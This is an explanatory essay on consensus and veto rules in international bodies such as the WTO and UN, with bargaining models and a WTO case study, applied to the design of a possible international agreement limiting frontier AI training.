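# Consensus rules, single-state vetoes and the durability of international AI agreements

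## What is a consensus rule, and where can one state block an agreement?

Many international bodies that write rules on trade, climate and weapons act only when no member objects, so one government can block a decision that all the others want. Governments that want to limit dangerous AI development will either negotiate in such a body or create a new one and choose its rules. Either way, they will work with a few terms that diplomats often use loosely.

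### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Under a consensus rule, a body adopts a decision without a vote if no state present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, defines consensus this way in a footnote to its founding treaty, reprinted by South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries. A state therefore cannot block a decision if it misses the meeting, or if its delegate criticizes the decision without formally objecting.

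Under a consensus rule, a delegation that stays silent counts as agreeing. UNCITRAL (2007), a note by the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, collects UN lawyers' opinions on this. They advised that a delegation that does not expressly stand aside "must be deemed to have participated" in the consensus. If a delegation announces that it is not taking part but lets the chair declare the decision adopted, the lawyers treat it as absent.

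A government can therefore record its disagreement with a text without blocking it. In July 2025, for example, the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on cyber security without breaking the consensus on the report, as two UN disarmament officials describe in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026).

Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every member has to vote for the decision. Some UN usage is looser and also calls a vote unanimous when some states abstain and none votes no. The difference between consensus and unanimity matters most to a government that can accept a text but does not want its own public to see it approving, because under consensus it can stay silent rather than vote yes.

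Under majority voting, a state that objects has only its own vote. In a UN General Assembly committee, a proposal passes if more members vote yes than no, and the rules treat abstainers as not voting. On 25 November 2026, a committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Only 43% of the states taking part supported it. Under consensus, any one of the 57 opponents could have blocked it. The stakes were lower than in a treaty vote, however, because General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations.

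Many bodies raise the required majority to two-thirds or three-quarters for more important decisions, and some give members unequal numbers of votes. Weighted voting can give a member a veto even if the rules never mention one. If a decision needs a share *q* of the votes, any member that holds more than 1 − *q* can block it alone. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85% of the votes, so a member needs a little over 15% to block one, and only the United States has that much. In a body of 166 members with equal votes, one state could block a decision alone only if the required share were above 99.4%.

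The IMF figures come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note. The note also summarises academic data on 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes, though these figures don't show that many bodies apply different rules to different decisions.

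### Vetoes in the text and vetoes by habit

The best-known veto is the formal one in the UN Security Council. A resolution there needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can defeat it by voting against it. The UN Charter gives this power only to those five.

The WTO's veto grew out of practice. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that the 1947 trade agreement that preceded the organisation mentioned voting but not consensus. Its members got used to deciding without a vote. The WTO's founders then wrote this habit into the new treaty, but kept voting as a fallback for when consensus fails. Van den Bossche (2025), a former chair of the WTO's appeals tribunal, finds in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that members have used the fallback very few times in thirty years. The rules for review conferences of the Nuclear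 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also provide a fallback, a two-thirds vote on matters of substance after a 48-hour pause, but the parties have never adopted a decision that way.

These two kinds of veto are quite different in law. Where the rules of a UN organ provide for voting, a member that objects to a consensus has in effect asked for a vote, and the organ must hold one, so the proposal can still be adopted. If the majority drops the proposal instead, it does so by choice, usually because its members value the habit of consensus and expect to need it themselves one day. One participant can "hold the others to ransom," in a phrase UNCITRAL repeats, only where consensus is the sole permitted method.

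The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed forum in Geneva for negotiating arms treaties, works under a strict rule of that kind. The WTO applies the same kind of rule to plurilateral agreements, which bind only the members that join them. These agreements can enter the WTO's rulebook "exclusively by consensus". South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) adds that members cannot weaken the consensus standard through their rules of procedure. Those rules rank below the treaty, though they can set notice periods or send a deadlocked matter elsewhere.

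A consensus rule formally gives every state the same veto, but some states can hold out against pressure for years and others cannot. The number of states that object openly is also a poor guide to the amount of opposition. Ebo and Prizeman observe that states that share an objection can "hide behind" the one delegation that voices it.

### From the agenda to the expiry date

A state can first block an agreement before negotiations begin. Where members adopt a meeting's agenda by consensus, one of them can prevent the meeting. The United States did so at the WTO in 2021 to keep Venezuela from obtaining a panel on US trade restrictions, although WTO rules gave Venezuela a right to one. Negotiators then need a mandate. The Conference on Disarmament has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years because its members have not agreed on one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot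 hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026.

Next, the negotiators have to adopt a text. Much of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, supplies default rules for negotiators who have not written their own. Under Article 9, all the states that drew up a text must consent to its adoption, but at an international conference two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless a two-thirds majority chooses a different rule. A large treaty conference that works by consensus has therefore departed from the default.

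States can sometimes get round a block at this stage. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. States had used the same route in 1996 to adopt the treaty banning nuclear tests.

An adopted text binds nobody until it enters into force. Negotiators normally specify how many ratifications, or which ones, this requires. If they don't, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires consent from every negotiating state, so any one of them can hold up the treaty by doing nothing. If the treaty requires ratification by particular named states, each of those states can hold it up in the same way.

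Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that declines it, and the parties that accept it can apply it among themselves. Article 41 lets two or more parties modify a treaty between themselves if the treaty does not prohibit this and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact. A single state can usually veto an amendment only if the drafters chose a stricter clause. The WTO's rule on plurilateral agreements is one such clause, and India used it in 2024 to block an investment agreement that 126 other members had finished negotiating.

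A treaty in force still needs people and money. By April 2025 the United States had refused 86 times to let the WTO start appointing judges to its appeals tribunal. ITER, the international fusion energy project, requires unanimity on its budget and its choice of director-general. A state that could not prevent a treaty can use powers like these to leave it without staff.

The last point at which one state can block an agreement is renewal. If an agreement runs for a fixed term and an extension needs everyone's consent, any party can end it by withholding consent. The trade truce between the United States and China depends on renewals of this kind, and in September 2026 the two governments extended it by two months.

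### Staying out and getting out

A veto lets one state block an agreement for others, while a state that declines to join keeps only itself out. No voting rule can take away a state's right to decline. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. Even a state that joined the consensus on a text can still choose never to ratify it.

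Adopting a treaty by majority vote is therefore easier than getting states to join it. In 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state had taken part in the talks. An indispensable state, meaning one whose absence would defeat the purpose of an agreement, can do as much damage by staying away as by using a veto, although it cannot prevent the others from going ahead with whatever remains useful.

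The same convention governs exit. Article 54 allows a party to leave on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties agree. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes there is no right to leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party that leaves on either of those grounds must give twelve months' notice.

Article 62 also gives states a narrow way out after a fundamental change of circumstances. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) suggests that this could arise in an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That argument looks weak because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and they could hardly call this one unforeseen when analysts were writing about it before any agreement existed.

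When one party materially breaches a multilateral treaty, Article 60 lets the others suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement. The violator has no say, but a single ally of the violator can block this joint response. The other parties can still act individually. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position under the treaty.

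### The default

A veto prevents a decision, so its effect depends on the default, which is whatever holds if states decide nothing. Consensus favours the status quo, which is the usual complaint about it, but the status quo is sometimes an existing agreement, and a veto can then block changes that would weaken it.

| Decision that one state blocks | What holds afterwards | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
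| Mandate to negotiate | No talks | States that want no new rules |
| Amendment that must bind everyone | The old text | States content with the old text |
| Appointment of judges or inspectors | Empty posts | States that want weak enforcement |
| Renewal of a fixed-term agreement | The agreement lapses | States that want to be free of it |
| Termination of an open-ended agreement | The agreement continues | States that want to keep it |

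Suppose ten states accept a five-year limit on AI training. If the limit ends in year five unless all ten renew it, a state that wants to escape only has to object. If the limit continues unless all ten agree to end it, the same state has to persuade the other nine (or use a withdrawal clause, if the treaty has one). Both rules require unanimity, but the first lets a single state block renewal, while the second lets a single state block termination. Lawyers call the second rule reverse consensus, meaning that a measure takes effect, or stays in effect, unless every member agrees to stop it.

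### What an AI agreement would regulate

As of December 2026, there is no binding worldwide agreement to limit dangerous AI development. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), but neither step limits what anyone may build.

An effective agreement would probably start with large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models. Finke's analysis assumes a compute threshold, a limit on the number of operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train one model. Large runs need many specialised chips, so the parties would also want to know where the chips are and send inspectors to check. Finke notes that a fixed threshold would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.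 The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold to hold capabilities steady, and if each reduction needed consensus, one state could weaken the limit over time by refusing to change it.

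## Why does requiring everyone's consent weaken agreements, and why keep it?

When a body can tighten a limit only by consensus, each decision must pass without an objection, which becomes harder as the membership grows. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of this problem, most of which treat consensus and unanimity alike because one determined objector can stop a decision under either rule.

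### The arithmetic of agreement

If each state accepts a proposal with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* states accept is 0.98 to the power *n*. That is 0.96 for two states, 0.82 for ten, 0.08 for 128, and about 0.035 for 166, the membership of the WTO. For 166 states to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.996. Under a three-quarters majority rule, the same body would adopt a proposal about 94% of the time even if each state's probability of accepting were only 0.80.

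However, states don't decide independently, and the chance of agreement depends heavily on how their decisions are related. If all 166 always made the same decision, the chance of agreement would be 0.98, the same as for a single state. If no two states ever refused the same proposal, their 2% chances of refusing would add up, and 50 states would be enough to guarantee that one always refused.

In real bodies, allies and neighbours often take the same position, and if the 166 states voted as ten blocs, the chance of agreement would go back up to 0.82. An isolated state may also give way. In the 1980s EU members needed unanimity for a directive on pollution from large combustion plants, and the United Kingdom was the least willing. The other members compensated the UK's former allies, and the UK government, now isolated, made concessions, as Hovi and Sprinz (2006) recount in *The Limits of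 the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*.

But a change that wins over one state can lose another. A state that knows its consent is essential also has a reason to refuse a proposal it likes, because the others may offer it concessions to agree. The arithmetic shows how quickly small risks of refusal add up, but it predicts particular decisions poorly.

### How the default decides who has the leverage

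The arithmetic also assumes that the proposal is fixed, but negotiators usually weaken a proposal until everyone can accept it. How much they have to weaken it depends on what happens if they reach no agreement.

Suppose three states are negotiating a limit on AI training, and its stringency runs from 0 (no limit) upwards. A reluctant state prefers a stringency of 2, a moderate state 6 and a strict state 9. Each accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preferred level as the default is.

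| Situation | Default | What unanimity allows | What two votes out of three allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement yet | 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 12 |
| Agreement in force at 8 | 8 | Only 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Agreement has expired | 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 12 |

With no agreement in place, the reluctant state is 2 away from the default, so it accepts nothing above 4. The other two would accept much more, but unanimity limits the agreement to 4. Once an agreement is in force at 8, the same rule protects it. The reluctant and moderate states would both like to weaken it, but the strict state, which is only 1 away from 8, can refuse. If the agreement expires, the default drops back to 0 and the ceiling to 4, so the reluctant state regains its leverage without having to persuade anybody.

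States that would otherwise adopt nothing above 4 could still reach an agreement at 8 if the strict state paid the reluctant one to accept it, or if the reluctant state signed under a government keener on the agreement than the current one.

The first row of the table illustrates what the political scientist Arild Underdal, in a 1980 book on fisheries management, called the law of the least ambitious programme. Under this law, as Hovi and Sprinz quote it, collective action "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party." Underdal assumed that a decision normally needs the consent of every state it applies to, that governments weigh the expected consequences of each option, and that they care only about their own gains and losses. The law also applies only if states consider the measure "only on its own merits", with no side deals. In 1998 Underdal narrowed it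 further, to indispensable parties. Any other state can stay outside an agreement but can't limit it to what that state would accept.

Hovi and Sprinz object that the law describes how new agreements are made and fits existing ones badly. When states fail to reach a new agreement, each goes its own way, but when they fail to agree on changing an existing one, it usually stays in force, so the state that likes it most decides how much it can change. In 1996 and 1997 the UK led a group of governments that wanted to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice. Changing the EU treaties required unanimity, which the group couldn't get, so the Court kept its powers. Similarly, any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the UN sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, any permanent member could veto lifting them.

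An agreement can become less effective even if its terms stay the same. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Community in the 1980s, argued that policies go out of date as circumstances change, and that under unanimity they stay unchanged as long as even one member prefers them. He called this the joint-decision trap. A fixed compute threshold would be an extreme case, because it is gradually undermined by better algorithms. Suppose these cut the agreement's real stringency from 8 to 5. The moderate and strict states would both prefer 6 to 5, but the reluctant state, which never wanted more than 2, could block any tightening.

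A more general theory covers both weak new agreements and old ones that are hard to change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change therefore requires an alternative that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. Adding a veto player can reduce the number of such alternatives or leave it the same, but can't increase it. Moving the players' preferences further apart generally reduces it too.

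Tsebelis also found that some veto players make no difference. In the example, the moderate state could lose its veto without changing any entry in the unanimity column, because its preference lies between those of the other two. Adding a hundred states with preferences between 2 and 9 would change nothing either, but adding one with a preference of 1 would halve the ceiling on a new agreement, from 4 to 2. The size of a body therefore matters less than a calculation based on independent refusals suggests, and the states at the extremes matter more. Unanimity becomes more restrictive when an agreement covers many separate issues, because fewer states will then have preferences between those of the others on every issue.

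The theory assumes that states have fixed preferences and vote accordingly. Tsebelis's main international example is the European Union, which in 1987 replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting for much of its legislation. Members then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Tsebelis argues that anyone who likes the status quo should also like the vetoes that protect it, and so doesn't conclude that vetoes are bad.

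This still leaves open where between 0 and 4 the three states would end up. All of them prefer 2 to anything lower, but above 2 their interests conflict. Suppose the chair will put only two options to them, 2 and 3. If 3 comes first, the reluctant state rejects it, knowing that the others will take 2 rather than nothing. If 2 comes first, the others reject it, knowing that the reluctant state prefers 3 to nothing. The option that comes last wins, so whoever sets the order has some power even when every state has a veto. Hovi and Sprinz use a version of this example to show that unanimity doesn't always favour the least ambitious proposal.

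### What a holdout can charge

When states argue over 2 or 3, they are dividing the gains from a deal they all want. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock thought this kind of bargaining was the real drawback of unanimity. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act.

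They answer by weighing two costs. Imposed costs are what a member expects to lose when the others take decisions that harm it. These costs fall as more members must consent, and reach zero at unanimity, because each member can then block any decision that would harm it. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise as more members must consent. The best rule is the *K* that minimizes *C*(*K*) + *D*(*K*), where *C*(*K*) is the imposed cost and *D*(*K*) is the decision cost when *K* members must agree.

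Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise sharply near unanimity, because each member then has "a monopoly of an essential resource", its consent. Suppose an agreement would be worth 10 to each of ten states. If all ten must consent, one of them can demand almost 90 from the others and still leave them slightly better off than with no agreement. If two states try this and each demands 60, the total is 120, but the other eight have only 80 to give, so the agreement fails even though all ten wanted it.

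When an agreement doesn't need everyone's consent, a state has little to gain from holding out, because the others can replace its vote and go ahead. For this reason, Buchanan and Tullock argue in the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* that even a small step away from unanimity sharply reduces the time and effort of bargaining.

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models this tactic formally. Negotiators can announce in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level, and each announcement holds with some probability, much as a government may or may not be able to back down from a public promise. Under unanimity, a wasteful outcome is always possible, but an efficient one is possible only if the group is small enough and the announcements are likely enough to hold.

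A holdout can also ask for something other than money. Diplomats call it issue linkage when a state makes its consent on one subject depend on what it gets on another. For example, a government with no objection to chip inspections could block them until its trading partners lifted a tariff. Linkage can also rescue agreements, because supporters can use it to compensate a state that would really lose from a measure. But supporters often can't tell that state from one that is bluffing. Maggi and Morelli (2003) note in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that once compensation is available, a member that favours a measure may vote against it in the hope of receiving it.

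### The case for keeping consensus

Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that everyone would choose unanimity if bargaining took no time or effort. A measure worth adopting produces more gains than losses, so the winners can compensate the losers until everyone agrees. If no terms satisfy everyone, the measure's losses probably outweigh its gains. A majority can adopt a measure without weighing the two, because it can leave the losses with the minority.

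In the three-state example, with no agreement in force, two states could vote to impose a stringency of 6 on the reluctant third. That is 4 away from what it wants, while having no agreement is only 2 away, so the vote would leave it worse off than before the talks began. Requiring unanimity prevents this. Even Buchanan and Tullock, who stressed the time and effort that bargaining takes, thought people would accept a great deal of it where a collective decision could do them severe damage, such as taking their property. Governments may well see a vote to shut down their most advanced AI projects as a similar threat.

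States without a veto tend to seek a right to leave instead. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans analysed international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted voting than where they decide unanimously. They argue that weak states treat a right to leave as insurance against later decisions that harm them. If so, negotiators who remove the veto should expect demands for an easier way out.

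Defenders of consensus also say that it makes decisions more legitimate. A government that could have stopped a rule and didn't has less reason to say the rule was imposed on it, and consensus gives a small country the same formal say as a large one. The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Forethought summarises a survey of people who work at international organisations, in which perceived legitimacy was associated with regional membership, access for non-state groups and deliberative diplomacy. Consensus was not among these factors, although deliberation often accompanies it. The same survey linked consensus rules to a lower perceived ability to solve problems.

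The best argument for consensus is that a majority can outvote a sovereign state, but usually nobody can make that state carry out the decision. The economists Maggi and Morelli built a model around this problem, in which members face a series of proposals for joint action and each action works only if every member takes part. Some members gain on balance from taking part and others lose, and no member knows which side it will be on in future.

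In a simple example, an action brings each of ten states a benefit of 10. Its cost is 6 for each supporter, who gains 4 overall, and 18 for each opponent, who loses 8. If an authority could enforce the result of a vote, the best rule would be to act whenever at least seven states are in favour. Seven supporters would gain 28 in total and three opponents would lose 24, whereas with six supporters the losses would exceed the gains. In general, the best quota for *N* states is the smallest whole number that is at least *N*(*H* − *B*)/(*H* − *L*), where *B* is the benefit, *H* the opponents' cost and *L* the supporters' cost.

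Without an authority to enforce the vote, each of the three opponents can save itself 8 by staying out. It will take part only if the future cooperation it would otherwise lose is worth at least that much:

*H* − *B* ≤ *δU*/(1 − *δ*)

Here *U* is the average gain per member from each proposal under the voting rule. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. If each state independently favours a given proposal with probability 0.8, *U* is about 1.74 under the seven-vote rule, and opponents comply only if *δ* is at least about 0.82. Below that level, unanimity is the best workable rule. Unanimity yields only about 0.43 per proposal, roughly a quarter as much, but no state has a reason to defect because none has to act against its own interest.

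A compromise quota of eight or nine votes would not help in this model. An opponent would still save 8 by defecting, and the future cooperation at stake would be worth less because the group would act less often. Maggi and Morelli expect majority voting in organisations where governments are stable and decisions are frequent, because the discount factor is higher there. They also expect it among states with similar preferences, which value cooperation more. For a middle range of discount factors, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority voting for technical ones.

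Limits on AI development would be among the highest-stakes decisions states make, so this reasoning favours unanimity for the main limits and majority voting for matters such as reporting formats. But the model makes the strong assumptions that its members are equally powerful, that they can all see who has defected, and that one absent member ruins the whole action. In an AI agreement, seeing who has defected would take inspections. The last assumption fits an indispensable state much better than most of the WTO's 166 members, and where fewer states are enough, the willing ones can act as a club. Good compliance under unanimity also partly reflects low ambition, because a state that agreed only to what it already wanted to do has little reason to cheat.

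### Consensus among unequal states

Consensus protects weak states only if they can use their vetoes. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, studied how consensus worked in practice at the WTO and the trade agreement that preceded it. Governments launched rounds of trade talks through what Steinberg calls law-based bargaining, in which they respect each other's right to object and the results benefit everyone roughly equally. They closed the rounds, and made the binding rules, through power-based bargaining, in which powerful states used pressure from outside the consensus rules to get results that favoured them and could leave others worse off than before.

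A consensus rule should prevent that last outcome, because a state can refuse anything worse than the default, but the outcome becomes possible if a powerful state can punish refusal. In the three-state example, the reluctant state accepts nothing above 4 when the default is 0. If the others can credibly threaten it with a penalty worth 3 points of stringency, it will accept anything up to 7, even though it still has its veto, because refusing would leave it worse off.

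Steinberg found that the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda in this way, and called consensus at the WTO "organized hypocrisy", since the members observe formal equality while the powerful ones decide the substance. The powerful states had their own reason to keep the rule. Any government could object, so each had a reason to reveal what it would and wouldn't accept, and the powerful states used this information to draft proposals that would pass.

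This weakens the case for consensus as protection for small countries. It also means that a consensus body can produce more ambitious rules than the least willing state would like, if the powerful states want them. Powerful states have much less leverage over one another than over small ones. Maggi and Morelli suspect that, where members differ in power, the best workable rule may give a veto only to the strongest members, because they lose least if cooperation breaks down and are therefore the hardest to hold to an agreement. They offer this as an intuition and did not work it out formally.

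Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, put less blame on great powers. They think the main difficulty is intellectual, because every major voting system either makes decisions hard to reach or leaves some members' legitimate interests unprotected. They believe quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on an issue costs a member more than the last, could solve the problem in theory, but they don't expect governments to adopt it soon.

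*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* suggests a more modest change, which is to keep seeking consensus but under "a visible shadow of a vote". If members know that a vote will follow a deadlock, a state that is only holding out for a better deal has less to gain from waiting. A state with a serious objection could still lose the vote and then refuse to comply, so the threat works best when the losers would rather comply than see the body collapse.

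## What did consensus do to world trade rules?

WTO members need consensus to renew a temporary promise, appoint appeal judges or add a new agreement to the rulebook. In each case, one or two governments have held out against nearly all the others. The effect depended on what happened by default when members failed to agree, and the other members often found a partial workaround.

### A promise that needed renewing

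In May 1998, trade ministers meeting in Geneva declared that they would keep electronic transmissions, such as downloaded music or software, free of customs duties. This moratorium was only a political promise outside the agreements that the WTO's dispute system covers, so no member could bring a case against another for breaking it, as Jose explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026).

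The moratorium was also temporary. An extension normally ran to the next ministerial conference, usually about two years away, and needed consensus. Members had extended it eleven times by 2024, counting two extensions that revived it after a lapse. The first lapse came in 1999, when the Seattle conference collapsed, and the second in 2003, after the Cancún conference did. Nobody was objecting to the moratorium either time; it lapsed along with everything else under negotiation. The 2026 lapse was the third, though some news reports called it the first.

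In 1998 the promise cost governments very little, because few products crossed borders digitally. The cost grew as books, films and software moved online, since the moratorium lets a government charge duty on a printed book but not on the same book as a download. Jose finds that developing countries worry even more about revenue they have never collected but would like to collect from foreign digital services. Many have weak tax systems and find duties easier to collect than taxes on consumption or profits. Some also want duties to protect young digital firms from established foreign ones.

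Supporters of the moratorium cite economic models in which duties raise little money and do more harm than good, because they make digital inputs more expensive for every other business. The models that predict large revenue losses start from different assumptions, so the two sides have mostly failed to address each other's arguments. They also never agreed on what an "electronic transmission" is. The moratorium covered only the signal on the narrowest reading, which is worth almost nothing, but on the broadest it covered the content the signal carries, such as a film.

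No member ever charged such a duty. Indonesia came closest in 2018, when it created a tariff heading for digital goods but set the rate at zero. Jose thinks the practical difficulty of collecting the duties probably restrained governments more than the moratorium did.

By 2022 renewal was no longer routine. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block it, and ministers agreed only in the last days of their conference. For the first time they set an end date, March 2024, which they or the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, could extend. The next decision, in 2024, set the expiry at the following conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and did not mention another extension.

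### The bargaining in Yaoundé

That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. The United States and several co-sponsors wanted a permanent moratorium with the broad definition. Brazil and the group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states wanted to extend the existing one to the next conference. India and South Africa at first insisted that it expire as agreed, but gave way.

On Sunday 29 March, diplomats sought a compromise: an extension of four years plus a one-year buffer. A draft that day would have extended the ban to 30 June 2031, according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Members Debate Five-Year Extension of E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). Brazil then offered four years with a review halfway through, but won too little support, according to Le Poidevin's *WTO suffers fresh blow after reform push hits wall in Cameroon* (2026). Brazil and Turkey refused the last version, which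 ran to 31 December 2030, and the conference closed in the early hours of Monday without an extension.

| Member | Position at Yaoundé | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Permanent, then until the end of 2030 | Four years |
| Brazil | Two years, then an offer of four with a review halfway | Still against a four-year extension |
| Turkey | Two years | Would not block the longer extension |
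| India | Expiry, then an extension | Four years |

If Brazil's four years ran from the expiry date, the two sides were at one point only nine months and a review clause apart. Such a small gap is hard to explain by the moratorium alone. Diplomatic sources told AFP that Brazil was protesting at the lack of progress on agriculture, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil’s objection pushes crunch WTO talks down to the wire* (2026). Brazil also had concerns about the moratorium itself. One of its diplomats said in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026) that nobody could predict what e-commerce would look like in four or five years.

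If Brazil was using the moratorium to extract concessions on farming, it misjudged how much the United States would concede. Keith Rockwell, a trade analyst and former WTO director, told Le Poidevin that the United States would once have "swallowed hard" and made the concessions, because it felt responsible for the system. This time dozens of countries, including nearly all its major trading partners, had already promised the United States not to tax its digital exports, so it was quite comfortable with letting the moratorium lapse.

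### Who was to blame

The US government blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking the extension, saying that 164 members had agreed to it (Office of the US Trade Representative, *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). But 164 is only the number of members that did not object, and some of them may have been glad that Brazil objected.

In *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, Goh (2026) blames Washington for the failure. Goh wrote for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and relied on participants who did not want to be named. They said that the United States made the moratorium its main demand and tied progress on other subjects to it. It also apparently told African governments that it would renew their preferential access to the US market only if they accepted a permanent moratorium. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, another dispatch for the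 network, cites unnamed participants who said that Brazil's ambassador made a similar complaint to the General Council in May. According to them, the ambassador said that one delegation had refused to discuss anything else until it got more than four years.

The two accounts are compatible. Brazil and Turkey would have accepted two years, but the United States would not. Brazil and Turkey became the blockers because the last text considered was the longer one. If the chair had closed with a two-year text instead, the United States would have had to accept it or take the blame for blocking it. Washington is right about who objected, but that is weak evidence of which side was being unreasonable.

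A second moratorium lapsed alongside the first. WTO members can sometimes complain about a measure that breaks no rule but deprives them of a benefit they expected. Under this moratorium, they had long agreed not to bring such complaints under the WTO's intellectual-property agreement, which reassured governments that control medicine prices or license generic drugs. Colombia called the moratorium essential for public health and asked to extend it by three to six months. Goh reports that two members refused. The minister who told the conference about the refusals did not name them. In earlier years, members had tended to renew the two moratoria together because each side had something the other wanted. At Yaoundé, that link meant that disagreement over one moratorium could also hold up the other.

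### What Geneva has done since

In May 2026 Turkey told the General Council that it would no longer block agreement, according to the WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum* (2026). Turkey had complained that ministers were deciding before anyone had settled what a transmission was, according to Kanth (2026) in *Trade*. India said it could accept four years for both moratoria, which Kanth's sources attributed to pressure in its trade talks with the United States. That left Brazil as the main open objector, and it did not change its position.

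Without waiting for consensus, the United States and 18 other members announced that from 8 May they would charge no duties on electronic transmissions among themselves. The group had grown to 23 by the end of the month. The EU still wanted to restore the moratorium for all members, and in July it welcomed the chair's plan for new consultations after the summer (EEAS, *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026*, 2026). The General Council met again in October but took no decision, so the moratorium remained lapsed (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, around when the extension Brazil had asked for would have ended.

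So far the lapse has changed little for people who download films. Jose does not expect duties soon, since customs officers would first have to decide what the product is, what it is worth and when it entered the country. The bigger change may be a shift from WTO talks to bilateral ones. A study that Jose cites examined US tariff deals with nine partners and found that the United States was seeking digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods. Several of the deals include a permanent promise not to charge duties on transmissions, broadly defined. A developing country that could rely on Brazil or India to resist this demand at the WTO has to face it alone in a bilateral negotiation.

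### How one member emptied the appeals tribunal

The WTO's dispute system contains both the best-known example of reverse consensus and the best-known way of defeating it. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a panel's ruling took effect only if members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it by objecting. The WTO's founders reversed this in 1995. Blocking a ruling now requires the agreement of every member, including the government that won, and no winning government has ever agreed. The same rule applies to setting up a panel, to rulings on appeal and to permission to retaliate against a member that will not comply.

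The founders kept ordinary consensus for appointments to the Appellate Body, the standing tribunal that heard appeals. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each case. The WTO's founding treaty lets governments vote when consensus fails, but a footnote requires the dispute body, which makes the appointments, to follow its own consensus rule. A single government could therefore block appointments even though it could not block rulings.

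In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint a South Korean member whose rulings it had criticised. From 2017 it refused to let the selection of new members begin. After that it only had to keep refusing as terms ran out and one member resigned. The tribunal had seven members at the start of 2017, four at the end of that year and three by October 2018. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one member, who could not hear an appeal alone. That member's term ended in November 2020.

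The United States had real grievances, which administrations of both parties pressed. They argued that the tribunal missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own past rulings as binding precedent and invented obligations that governments had never accepted, especially limits on duties against unfairly cheap imports. Other members shared some of this criticism. In 2019 a New Zealand ambassador drafted a decision that would have restated the limits on the tribunal's powers, but the United States replied that restating rules would not help until members understood why the tribunal had ignored them. A government that believes the tribunal has exceeded its mandate has few options at the WTO besides blocking appointments, because reverse consensus makes even a badly reasoned ruling almost impossible to reject.

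The block on appointments also lets a losing government stop a panel's ruling from being adopted by appealing it. The rules forbid members to adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a tribunal with no members stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Indonesia did it in December 2022, after the EU won a case over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it a month later, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The reverse-consensus rule is unchanged, but losing governments have regained much of the veto they had before 1995.

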